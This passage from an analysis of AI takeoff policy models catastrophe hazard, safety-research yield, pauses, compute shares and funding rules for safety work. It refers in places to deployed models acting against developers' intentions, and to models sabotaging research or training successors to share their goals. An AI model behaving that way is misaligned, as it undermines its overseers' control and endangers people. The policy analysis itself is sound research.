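$$\dot S = \sigma(F)\,y(s), \qquad y(s) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{s/0.05}$$

The yield $\sigma$ is the knowledge that a month of research adds at the usual 5 percent share, and in the scenario it is the same at every capability level. Half of this learning, such as what the developer learns from studying its deployed models, needs no dedicated compute. The other half has diminishing returns to compute, so putting all compute into safety research makes learning only 2.7 times as fast. Total compute $K$ does not appear in the equation, so a 5 percent share adds as much knowledge in the first month as in the eighteenth, when it represents eight times as many chips.

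The catastrophe hazard per month combines capability, speed and knowledge:

$$\lambda = \left[h_{\text{state}}(F) + h_{\text{step}}(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

State hazard accrues for each month spent at a capability level, because a deployed model has more chances to act against its developer's intentions the longer it runs. Step hazard accrues for each unit of capability gained, because nobody knows the properties of a stronger model while it is in training. Multiplying step hazard by speed gives a monthly rate. Each additional 0.69 units of knowledge $S$ halves both hazards. Adding up $\lambda$ over the whole takeoff gives the cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is again $1-e^{-H}$.

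In this model, the arrival date is deterministic and only the catastrophe is random. Once the developer has chosen its shares of compute, the capability equation fixes the month of arrival, when $F$ reaches 1. The date is endogenous because a smaller research share makes it later. Gan also assumes that the danger ends on that date, for instance because a top-expert-level AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe.

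### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*. In that example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The probability falls to about 40 percent under a safety-case regime, in which the government sets a maximum level of risk for each company and independent assessors judge how much risk the company poses. These probabilities correspond to cumulative hazards of 1.386 and 0.511.

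Estimating the productivity of safety research from the two probabilities requires an assumption about what the regime does. Gan treated it as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, during which safety research continues at its usual share and compute does not grow. The developer then follows the full-speed path a year late. Gan also assumed that half of the hazard at full speed is state hazard, and that three quarters of it falls in the upper half of the capability range.

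The yield that fits these assumptions is 0.0861, so a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. This scenario result depends heavily on the AI Futures Project's judgment of the risk under the safety-case regime. If the project had put that risk at 60 percent, a month would remove 3.6 percent of later hazard, and at 25 percent it would remove 12.6 percent.

### What a pause does

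During the 12-month pause, capability stays at zero and step hazard stops. State hazard starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as knowledge grows, so the pause adds about 0.018 to the cumulative hazard. Research adds 0.0861 units of knowledge a month, or 1.033 over the year. This multiplies all later hazard by $e^{-1.033}$, or 0.356, reducing it from 1.386 to 0.493. The total cumulative hazard is 0.511, which gives a 40 percent probability of catastrophe.

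The same reasoning gives the value of a month for a short pause at any date. Let $A$ be the cumulative hazard still ahead, $m$ the knowledge gained in a month, and $w$ the hazard per month of standing still. The value of a month is

$$v = mA - w$$

At the start of the takeoff, one month of pause removes a net 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117 of cumulative hazard. Twelve months remove 0.875, less than twelve times as much, because each month of research leaves less hazard for the next month's research to remove.

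Gan's formulas for the full-speed path give the following values. The last row shows the weakest safety research for which a short pause still lowers risk, with full-speed risk held at 75 percent.

| Month when the pause begins | 0 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard still ahead, $A$ | 1.386 | 1.344 | 1.229 | 1.048 | 0.914 | 0.661 |
| Hazard per month of standing still, $w$ | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.183 |
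| Value of a month, $v$ | 0.117 | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.039 | −0.009 | −0.126 |
| Share of later hazard that a month of research must remove | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 24% |

Just before month 16, a month of delay starts to increase the risk. By then the current model is so dangerous, and so little of the takeoff remains, that another month of exposure adds more risk than a month of research can remove. The last row matters more for a planner who doubts the fitted yield. At the start, a pause lowers risk even if safety research is only a fiftieth as productive as in the scenario, but at month 15 the research has to be more than half as productive. Uncertainty about the yield is therefore a weak objection to an early pause but a serious one to a late pause.

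### Slower research instead of a pause

A developer can also delay arrival by putting less compute into capability research throughout the takeoff. The delay is smaller than one might expect, because compute keeps growing. If $T_0$ is the full-speed arrival date and $x_0$ the full-speed research share, a constant share $x$ gives the arrival date $T$ from

$$e^{\gamma T} = 1 + \sqrt{x_0/x}\,\left(e^{\gamma T_0}-1\right)$$

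$\gamma$ is the rate at which research capacity grows. Capacity is the square root of research compute, so it doubles once a year while compute doubles twice. Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent divides research speed by $\sqrt2$. If compute stayed constant, the takeoff would stretch from 18 months to 25.5. With growing compute, $e^{\gamma T_0}$ is 2.83, and the formula gives 1 + 1.414 × 1.83, or 3.59. Capacity reaches 3.59 times its starting level after 22.1 months, so halving the share delays the end of the takeoff by only 4.1 months. The delay is shorter than with constant compute because the developer does the extra research later, when it has more chips.

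*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports the catastrophe probability for several constant shares of compute devoted to capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent in every case, and any compute taken from capability research goes to customers.

| Research share | 95% | 50% | 25% | 11% | 7.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff, months | 14.6 | 18.0 | 22.1 | 27.7 | 30.0 |
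| Probability of catastrophe | 81% | 75% | 66% | 53% | 47% |

The reduction comes entirely from extra calendar time for safety research, since no extra compute goes to it. The probability of catastrophe is 47 percent when slower research causes a year's delay, compared with 40 percent after the pause. The pause reduces the risk more because all twelve extra months of learning come before the dangerous part of the takeoff. With slower research, the extra months build up gradually, and the developer also spends longer at the most dangerous levels.

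At the 50 percent share, the value of a month is 0.083, so one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.386 to about 1.303, a cut of 6 percent. (A month of research also removes 8.3 percent of later hazard, but the matching digits are a coincidence.) The extra knowledge from that month removes 0.108, and the extra exposure adds about 0.026. Moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research delays arrival by 0.11 months, or about three days, which lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.009.

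### When a month of delay adds risk

If developers learn nothing from safety research, $m$ is zero and the value of a month is $-w$, so slowing only adds exposure. Gan analyzed a rule that holds capability research at 7.7 percent of compute. The takeoff again lasts 30 months instead of 18, but with no learning the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that makes developers do their research with models 21 months old raises it by 16.8 points, because it slows research most near the end of the takeoff, when each month is most dangerous.

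Delay can also be harmful when safety research works well. Suppose the only danger is a state hazard of $h$ a month that is the same at every capability level. Knowledge grows with the calendar at the rate $\sigma$, so a takeoff of length $T$ has a cumulative hazard of

$$H = \int_0^T h\,e^{-\sigma t}\,dt$$

One more month leaves the risk in the earlier months unchanged and adds $h\,e^{-\sigma T}$ to the total. Learning makes this amount smaller than the risk in any earlier month, but it is always positive. Delay reduces the total risk only if stronger models are more dangerous to operate or building them is itself dangerous.

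A short takeoff also lowers the value of a month of delay, because the same total danger is spread over fewer months. With a 9-month takeoff and 75 percent risk, the danger added by a month of exposure is 0.064 instead of 0.026, while the benefit of the extra knowledge hardly changes, so the value of the month falls from 0.083 to about 0.046.

Growing compute creates an exception to the rule that delay without learning is harmful. Gan considered a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff during which safety research achieves nothing. Compute quadruples during the pause, so the developer then moves through the later levels faster than it would have without pausing and finishes only 5.2 months late. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but spending less time at the dangerous levels removes 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. The same pause raises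 the risk if it starts after month 12.8.

This exception assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so moving through the same levels faster does not change the total step hazard. If hazard rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up after a pause could add more risk than the pause removed. This worry is called compute overhang, after the stock of unused chips that would make the next burst of progress very fast.

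### Why better safety research can lower the value of a month

In the scenario, more productive safety research makes slowing more valuable only up to a point. With better research, each extra month removes a larger share of the hazard ahead, but the months already available have also removed more of it, so less is left to remove.

A simplified version shows where the turning point comes from. Suppose all the danger comes at month 16, with a cumulative hazard of $A_0$ before any safety knowledge. By then, research has cut it to $A_0e^{-16\sigma}$, and one more month of research saves about

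$$\sigma A_0\,e^{-16\sigma}$$

The saving from an extra month is zero when $\sigma$ is zero and largest when $\sigma$ is 1/16, or about 6 percent a month. The extra month saves 1.5 percent of $A_0$ at a yield of 2 percent a month, 2.3 percent at 6 percent, and only 1.4 percent at 15 percent. Exposure moves the peak to a somewhat higher yield, because better research also makes the months of waiting less dangerous.

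*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that, in its full model, a month of delay is worth the most to a developer with a 50 percent research share when the yield is close to the fitted value of 8.6 percent. For a very slow developer, the peak is at a far lower yield. A developer with only 0.06 percent of its compute in capability research has a takeoff lasting 69 months and faces most of the danger after five years of learning. A 10 percent rise in the yield then lowers the value of a month by a third, compared with 2 percent for the developer at full speed.

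Better safety research therefore makes delay more valuable when research is weak and less valuable when it is strong. A planner who thinks alignment research barely works has little reason to slow down, and one who thinks it works very well doesn't need much extra time. The case for delay is strongest for a planner who thinks research works moderately well but there is too little time for it.

### If the risk at full speed is lower than 75 percent

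Many people put the danger well below the AI Futures Project's figure. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 percent. Those figures include futures in which developers go slowly or the takeoff never happens, so the figures for a full-speed takeoff should be higher. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives the value of a month's pause at lower levels of risk, assuming the pause still removes the same proportion of the hazard.

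| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard at full speed | 1.386 | 0.288 | 0.105 | 0.051 |
| Probability after the 12-month pause | 40% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Value of a month at a 50% research share | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.0063 | 0.0031 |

The value of a month of delay shrinks in proportion to the cumulative hazard but keeps its sign, because halving all the hazards halves both the hazard that a month of learning removes and the hazard that a month of exposure adds. Two people who agree about the yield and about when the danger comes should therefore agree on whether a month of delay lowers the risk, even if one puts that risk at 75 percent and the other at 5 percent.

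Planners with different estimates of the risk may still disagree about whether to delay by a month, because the other losses from delay do not shrink with the risk. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a month's delay reduces the value of a good outcome by about 0.25 percent. At 75 percent risk, the benefit of the month is 33 times as large as this loss. At 5 percent risk, the benefit is only slightly larger than the loss, and a planner who also counted the people who die while waiting for better medicine, as Bostrom does, might well reject the delay.

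Gan also found that one result about regulation stays the same when the risk is lower. Suppose a regulator promises to keep the catastrophe hazard below 0.0492 a month and to delay no capability level by more than a year. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Reducing the hazard to the ceiling takes 4.05 units of knowledge. A developer that puts all its compute into safety research gains 0.236 units a month, so it needs at least 17.2 months and has 30 under the two promises. The regulator can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as in the scenario. Gan got the same 57 percent at full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, lowering the ceiling along with the risk, to 0.0018 a month in the last case. Keeping the original ceiling in a less dangerous world would be a much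 weaker promise.

### The argument that faster is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that concern for long-term survival should usually favour faster technological progress. In the simplest version, in a 2024 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, the catastrophe hazard $\delta$ depends only on the level of technology $A$. The cumulative hazard over all future time is then a sum over levels of technology:

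$$X = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA$$

Faster progress means a larger $\dot A$ and less time at each level. If a dangerous stage carries a hazard of 1 percent a year and takes 20 years to pass through, it adds 0.2 to the total hazard. At double speed it adds 0.1. Faster progress may therefore make the next few years more dangerous while still lowering the total. If progress stops at the present level, any constant hazard there, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe.

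The argument requires the total $X$ to be finite, meaning that technology eventually makes the world ever safer. If $X$ is infinite, catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress. The argument also requires progress to speed up evenly across all technologies, so it does not cover speeding up AI alone, or slowing AI alone while other work continues.

Whether delay reduces the risk depends most on whether safety improves over time independently of technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it does. The hazard is $A_t x_t$, where technology $A_t$ grows as $(1+t)^k$ and $x_t = (1+t)^{-2}$ represents policies and tools that improve on their own schedule. For $k$ below 1, the cumulative hazard is $1/(1-k)$. At $k = 0.5$ it is 2, and civilisation survives with a probability of 14 percent. At $k = 0.8$ it is 5, and the probability is below 1 percent. At $k = 1$ or more, the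 cumulative hazard is infinite and the probability of survival is zero.

In the takeoff model, safety knowledge grows at a constant rate per month whatever the level of capability, so a developer that goes faster reaches each level knowing less. When safety research achieves nothing, that difference disappears. Gan finds that slowing then raises risk, for the same reason as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. Slowing would also raise risk if knowledge came entirely from building stronger models, so that $S$ depended on capability alone, because a slower developer would spend longer at each level without knowing more.

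The disagreement is therefore about where safety knowledge comes from. Some of it clearly needs strong models, because researchers can't study deception in a model too weak to deceive. Some of it needs time for experiments to finish and for people to understand the results. Gan assumes a constant yield, which makes safety knowledge depend only on time. The opposite view, that it depends only on model strength, is also an assumption.

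Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second argument relies on policy. A planner can give up part of society's consumption to lower the hazard. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, society will give up more and more of it for safety. The hazard then rises at first and later falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Kuznets's curve for inequality. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. In their simulation, with a present hazard of 0.1 percent a year, civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of surviving, and a sudden ten-year jump in technology raises this by 0.7 percentage points.

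The takeoff model can't be used to rebut this argument, because its safety spending does not respond to wealth. But in the simulation, potential consumption grows by 2 percent a year and the hazard peaks about a century after the 1949 starting point. A takeoff of only 18 months probably gives governments too little time to become more cautious as their citizens get richer. The argument also assumes that the planner's policy is optimal, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the conclusion.

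The takeoff model also leaves out the dangers that advanced AI might remove, which were the only downside of waiting for the finished system. At 0.1 percent a year, they add less than 0.0001 to the downside of a month's delay, negligible beside the scenario's 0.083. At 1 percent a year they add 0.0008, which is still small when the full-speed risk is 75 percent but would cancel more than a quarter of the month's benefit if that risk were 5 percent.

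Both sides also need to know how step hazard depends on speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let it rise with speed to a power $\zeta$. With $\zeta = 1$, as in Gan's equation, each step carries the same risk however quickly it comes. With $\zeta$ above 1, running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in turn, so going faster adds step hazard. Optimal policy can make up for this, because rising danger prompts more caution. With the parameter values in their simulation, and once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as $\zeta$ is below 5. They add that this result probably overstates the benefit of acceleration, because it assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases can do this, but protective equipment only covers the laboratory that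 uses it.

Without learning or policy, the safest speed is easy to find. Write $f$ for speed. The hazard per unit of capability is

$$\frac{h_{\text{state}}}{f} + h_{\text{step}}\,f^{\zeta-1}$$

If $\zeta$ is above 1, the total risk is lowest at the speed where going slightly faster would add as much step hazard as it would remove in state hazard. In Gan's scenario, the two hazards are equal at the present speed. The present speed is then already the safest if $\zeta = 2$, while the safest speed is about 20 percent slower if $\zeta = 3$ and about 60 percent faster if $\zeta = 1.5$. The safest speed is never zero as long as there is any state hazard.

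## Should extra safety work be paid for by slowing capability research?

In the takeoff examples so far, safety research kept 5 percent of compute, so slowing capability research helped only by giving safety research more months. A developer can also give safety research more compute. AI then arrives later only if that compute comes from capability research rather than from serving customers.

Gan compares the two sources for a company that starts the takeoff with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. A regulator sets the shares to minimize the probability of catastrophe, subject to two limits. No capability level may arrive more than 12 months late, since a rival might then overtake the company. The service that customers lose also may not exceed a service budget, which in the main case is 11.5 percent of what they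 would receive during an 18-month takeoff at full speed, or about 2.1 months of average service.

The value of service is the square root of the compute that customers use multiplied by the quality of the model, which rises tenfold by the end of the takeoff. Customers who keep a quarter of their compute therefore keep half of their service, and each further cut of the same size reduces service by more than the one before. Suppose the regulator uses the whole budget on one constant cut to customers' compute. Customers keep 78 percent of their compute and 88.5 percent of their service. Their share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, and the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. Nearly three times the compute makes safety research only 36 percent faster, because half of its learning needs no dedicated compute. In the scenario, this still cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75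 to 57.7 percent without any delay.

### One more percentage point for safety

Suppose the regulator gives safety research one more percentage point of compute. The extra safety research lowers cumulative hazard by 0.033, whether the point comes from compute that serves customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research also delays arrival by about three days. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, which lowers hazard by another 0.010, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level, which adds 0.002. The total reduction is 0.041, about a quarter more than when the point comes from compute that serves customers.

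This advantage depends on how well safety research works. At a tenth of the fitted productivity, the extra exposure outweighs the extra knowledge, and taking the point from customers removes more hazard than taking it from capability research. The two sources remove the same amount of hazard at about 16 percent of the fitted productivity.

Customers lose the equivalent of 6.9 days of average service if they give up a point of compute for safety work. If the point comes from capability research instead, they keep their compute but get each better model a little later, which is equivalent to losing 5.2 days. They also wait longer for whatever arrival brings, and how much they lose by waiting depends on what happens to the compute used for capability research once there is no more capability to gain.

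Gan considers two extreme cases. If customers can use all the compute that arrival frees, their share rises from 35.2 to 95 percent, and their service rises by 64 percent. If the chips suit only training, or demand is too low, customers get no more than their original 45 percent, and service rises by only 13 percent. Anthropic's registration statement for its stock market listing offers support for both. It describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", but also warns that leased infrastructure might fit future needs poorly.

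| One more point of compute for safety | From customers | From research, if customers can use the freed compute | From research, if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard removed | 0.033 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Delay of arrival | none | 3 days | 3 days |
| Days of average service lost | 6.9 | 11.6 | 6.5 |
| Hazard removed per week of service lost | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.044 |

Customers are the cheaper source if they can use the freed compute, and capability research is cheaper if they cannot. The dividing line follows from the same numbers. A point from research removes 1.25 times as much hazard, so it is worth up to 1.25 × 6.9, or 8.6 days of service. Later models use up 5.2 of those days, leaving 3.4 to pay for the wait. Service just before arrival is nearly three times the average, so three days' delay is worth about 9.9 average days, multiplied by the proportional jump in service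 that customers are waiting for. If $i$ is the customers' share before arrival and $i_c$ their share afterwards, research is cheaper when

$$\sqrt{\frac{i_c}{i}} - 1 < \frac{1.25 \times 6.9 - 5.2}{9.9} \approx 0.34$$

With $i$ at 0.352, the condition holds when $i_c$, the share of compute customers will get after arrival, is below 0.352 × 1.34², or 63.5 percent. In that case, some of the compute for extra safety work should come from capability research, while above the threshold it should all come from customers' share.

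### The best rules within the budget

The threshold comes from comparing small changes. Gan searched for the best complete rule among rules with constant shares, rules that change the shares once during the takeoff, and rules with up to twelve stages. All use the 11.5 percent service budget.

| Probability of catastrophe | Only customers pay | Research may also pay, customers cannot use the freed compute |
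|---|---|---|
| Constant shares | 57.7% | 54.8% |
| Two stages | 52.1% | 51.1% |
| Twelve stages | 51.0% | 50.1% |

The 54.8 percent comes from cutting capability research to 40.7 percent of compute, with 14.3 percent going to safety and 45 percent to customers. This split delays arrival by 1.17 months. With twelve stages, no capability level arrives more than half a month late. If customers can use all the freed compute, taking compute for safety from capability research lowers the risk by at most 0.002 points.

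At this budget, when safety work happens matters more than where its compute comes from. The best two-stage rule that takes compute only from customers gives safety 25.8 percent of compute until capability reaches 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which takes about 12 months at full speed. It then returns safety to 5 percent for the last six months. The best twelve-stage rule starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and is back at 5 percent by the time capability is halfway up the scale. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, it lowers the risk to 13.8 percent. The funding threshold stays at 63.5 percent because scaling all the hazards leaves their ratios unchanged.

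### Why the safety work comes early

The value of safety knowledge is the hazard still ahead, $A$, which the monthly catastrophe hazard $\lambda$ gradually uses up. A unit of customers' compute becomes more valuable over time, because a fixed share of a growing stock is more chips, and better models make each chip more useful. The best plan keeps the last unit of safety compute worth as much as the last unit of customers' compute. If $s$ and $i$ are their shares, the ratio between them must fall:

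$$-\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{s}{i} = \frac{2\lambda}{A} + G - 2r + \mu\dot F$$

$G$ is the growth rate of compute, $r$ is the discount rate and $\mu\dot F$ is the growth rate of model quality. Compute growth less discounting is enough to make the ratio fall by 10.5 percent a month, and the other terms make it fall faster. (The equation doesn't apply once safety reaches the 5 percent minimum.)

Economists' growth models, including Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, usually lead to the opposite recommendation, because their planners spend more on safety as people get richer. In the takeoff model, the service budget weights a lost unit of service equally at every date, so growing wealth doesn't raise safety spending. The danger also ends at arrival, whereas in a growth model it can last for generations, with something always left to protect.

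The remaining difference is that safety learning in the takeoff model depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips in that share. If the learning that needs compute grew with the square root of the number of chips, the $G$ in the equation would cancel, and the ratio would at first fall by only a few percent a month.

Safety research might also become more productive as models get stronger. Gan shows that productivity would have to rise more than 3.2-fold over the takeoff for safety's share to grow relative to customers'. The largest rise tested was threefold, just below that threshold, which looks like too easy a test, but 3.2-fold is only a minimum. The required rise is roughly sixteenfold when the equation includes the hazards of the full-speed path. Early spending is therefore a fairly safe recommendation unless researchers can learn almost nothing about later models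 from current ones.

### What moves the funding threshold

The recommendation about who should pay is much less stable. The table shows the threshold when one assumption changes. Above 95 percent, research is the cheaper source even if customers can use all the freed compute. Below 45 percent, customers are cheaper even if they cannot use any of it. (For the 35 percent research share, that lower limit is 60 percent.)

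| Assumption (baseline value) | Changed to | Threshold | Changed to | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of research speed to compute (0.5) | 0.3 | 98% | 1 | 41% |
| Research share at full speed (50%) | 35% | 47% | 65% | 97% |
| Safety learning that needs no compute (50%) | 75% | 75% | 90% | 116% |
| Exponent in the value of service (0.5) | 0.25 | 240% | 0.75 | 43% |
| Productivity of safety research (1) | 0.1 | 38% | 2 | 65% |

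When research speed responds weakly to compute, or when research already has a large share of compute, taking a percentage point from research causes little delay, so customers lose little. If most safety learning needs no compute, extra compute adds little knowledge, but slowing capability research gives all the learning more time. Fudenberg and Koh's model is the limiting case, because safety in it advances at a fixed rate and slowing down is the only way to be safer.

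The result depends most on the exponent for the value of service, which measures how quickly customers' gains from more compute diminish. Gan cites estimates that demand for language models rises by only slightly more than 1 percent when prices fall by 1 percent. If prices reflect the value of the last unit of service, this implies an exponent near zero. Even at 0.1, the threshold is far above any possible share, so the resources for extra safety work should then always come from capability research. The estimates don't settle the matter, because long-run demand may respond more strongly as businesses find new uses. But they suggest that the baseline's square root is too favorable to taking resources from customer service.

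The length of the takeoff hardly affects the threshold, which is 61 percent for takeoffs of both 9 and 36 months. This is because a longer takeoff raises both the cost of taking compute from customers and the delay caused by taking it from research.

Uncertainty about safety research itself also causes only small losses. Gan compared constant rules across ten ways safety research might work, all without capability spillover. A rule chosen in advance was never more than 0.28 points worse than the best constant rule chosen with full knowledge. The regulator knows what each rule will cost customers, and the rules rank in nearly the same order however productive the research is.

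### Larger budgets favour slowing down

The 11.5 percent budget is a policy choice, and a larger budget strengthens the case for taking compute from capability research. Each further percentage point taken from customers does more harm because they have less left, while the harm from slowing research does not rise in the same way. At a budget of 30.2 percent, customers keep 22 percent of compute, and the threshold reaches 95 percent. Beyond that, taking compute from research does less harm even if customers can use all the compute that slowing research frees.

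At a budget of 69.1 percent, the best constant rule that takes compute only from customers leaves them 4.3 percent of the compute. The best twelve-stage rule that takes compute only from customers lowers the risk to 30 percent. If compute also comes from capability research, the risk falls to 21 percent with a delay of 2.8 months, or to 14.5 percent with a delay of about five months if customers cannot use the freed compute. With generous budgets, the cuts to research come mostly at the start of the takeoff. An early cut delays every later capability level, so more safety research is done before each one, and the company spends the extra time at levels that are still fairly safe.

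Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile, even with no value placed on future generations. A regulator who accepted that reasoning and thought the full-speed risk was anywhere near 75 percent would be unlikely to limit the budget to two months of lost AI service. For that regulator, the relevant budgets are the larger ones, which also take resources from capability research.

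### How much compute do companies spend on research?

The research share is the assumption that is easiest to check against company accounts. With the small budget, the resources for extra safety work should come from capability research if its share is above 64 percent, no matter how much customers can use, and from serving customers if its share is below 42 percent. Published figures fall on both sides of 64 percent.

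According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for serving users, so training and research together made up 69 percent. The $1 billion is part of a larger cost spread over several years. Gan uses a combined share of about three quarters.

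Gan takes two upper limits from Anthropic's registration statement: at most 38 percent of compute spending served paying customers in 2025, and at most 27 percent did in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62 percent in 2025 and 73 percent in the 2026 period, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Based on the 2026 figure, Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users as well as research, so capability research could still be below 64 percent.

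The shares may also have changed since. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third. A rule that used one half-year's accounts to set where safety compute comes from could be out of date before it took effect.

### A single choice between speed and safety

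Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues leave customers out of their model. Each firm chooses once how to divide its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. Because those resources are fixed, any that go to safety are taken from speed.

A simplified planner's problem shows what this leaves to decide. Suppose a planner puts a share $x$ of resources into speed and the rest into safety. The arrival hazard $h(x)$ rises with speed, the risk of doom $D$ falls with safety, and the planner discounts the future at the rate $\delta$. The planner chooses $x$ to maximise

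$$\frac{h(x)}{h(x)+\delta}\,\bigl[1-D(1-x)\bigr]$$

With an arrival hazard of 0.10 a year and a discount rate of 0.02, cutting the hazard by 6 percent lowers the first factor by about 1 percent. The planner should accept this slowdown if the resources it releases raise the chance of a good outcome by more than 1 percent of its level, for example from 50 to 51 percent. Unlike the planner, a competing firm also risks losing the prize when it slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

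Delay does no good by itself in this problem, because safety depends on the resources released and not on how long researchers have to use them. The takeoff model lets extra time improve safety, and it also lets the resources for safety work come from customers. With both changes, slowing research removes a quarter more hazard for each point of compute, but it is no longer the only way to supply those resources.

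### If the company has goals of its own

In Gan's model, the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and enforce the shares. If the regulator couldn't, the choice of funding source would matter more. Suppose the company takes 9.8 percentage points of compute from its customers as required, but secretly uses them for capability research. Its research share rises to 59.8 percent, AI arrives a month early, and the risk is about 77 percent instead of the 57.7 percent the regulator expects. If the rule instead required the company to cut research and it secretly didn't, the risk would stay at 75 percent.

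Evasion would be hard to detect. Cloud providers can tell training from serving customers, but telling safety research from capability research is much harder. Anthropic estimated, from rough labels for a single week, that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute. In a September 2026 White House accord, six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models and accept independent auditors, but the accord sets no amount of compute for safety.

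Companies also have a motive to spend part of any extra resources on speed. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources therefore always brings arrival forward. Whether it also raises the risk of doom depends on the size of the market. Extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the paper's three authors work. Compute taken from customers is an extra resource of this kind unless somebody enforces its use for safety.

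Anthropic's plans support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as saying that the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless AI can improve itself. The 12-month deadline is a rough stand-in for those rivals, since it doesn't move when the company slows down or speeds up. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where labs compete, a common rule lowers the risk by 69 points compared with racing. At the small budget, the choice between customers and research changes the risk by less than three points.

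### What happens after arrival

The comparison assumes that customers get the same share of compute after arrival wherever the compute for safety work came from. The results depend heavily on this assumption. Gan tried a version in which customers go back to getting only 45 percent of compute once the system is finished, while a slowed company may give them 93 percent. The best two-stage rule then delays AI by 9.6 months and reaches a risk of 38.6 percent within the same small budget. Customers appear to gain from the delay because this version assumes they get less compute after arrival than the finished system could provide. Proposals to slow AI by moving compute to customers make the same error if they count the extra service as a benefit without comparing it with what customers would have received after an earlier arrival.

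Customers may also take time to absorb the compute. If their use expands over 6 to 24 months after arrival, an earlier arrival brings the whole expansion forward, so delay loses more value and customers remain a better source of compute than research up to larger budgets. If their capacity to use compute instead grows with calendar time, regardless of when AI arrives, for example as businesses reorganise around AI, finishing early gains them less. Research then becomes the better source at the small budget if customers would need more than about 53 months from the start of the takeoff to be able to use all the compute.

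The assumption that danger ends at arrival has little effect on which source should fund safety work, but it greatly affects how safe the outcome is. If the final system's state hazard instead continues at its full level after arrival and falls only as safety knowledge grows, the funding threshold rises only from 63.5 to 65.8 percent, because both sources add knowledge that protects the later period in nearly the same ratio as before. But the probability of catastrophe is above 99 percent both at full speed and under the constant rule that spends the 11.5 percent budget on customer-funded safety work.

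## If progress can be slowed only briefly, when is the best time?

A government that slows its own AI companies may have to let them speed up again once a foreign rival comes close to overtaking them. It then has only a limited number of months of delay and has to choose when to use them. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and using American algorithms. An agreement with China could allow a delay of years, possibly decades.

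Gan's limit of 12 months' delay at every capability level is based on the one-year estimate. A company that pauses for a year and later makes up some of the lost time has still used all 12 months.

### Four rules for slowing down

The AI Futures Project proposes four rules. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies must use all their compute to serve outside customers. The government could impose it almost at once, although companies might generate training data beforehand for later use. The project's compute floors, described earlier, would reserve at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research. Companies would have to publish that safety research, so any capability research hidden in it would help their competitors too.

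A lag would bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. This would delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. A monthly risk ceiling would be the hardest rule to run well. For example, it could limit each company to a 1 percent chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe, as judged by independent assessors. A company could respond by withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer but less efficient design, without necessarily slowing down.

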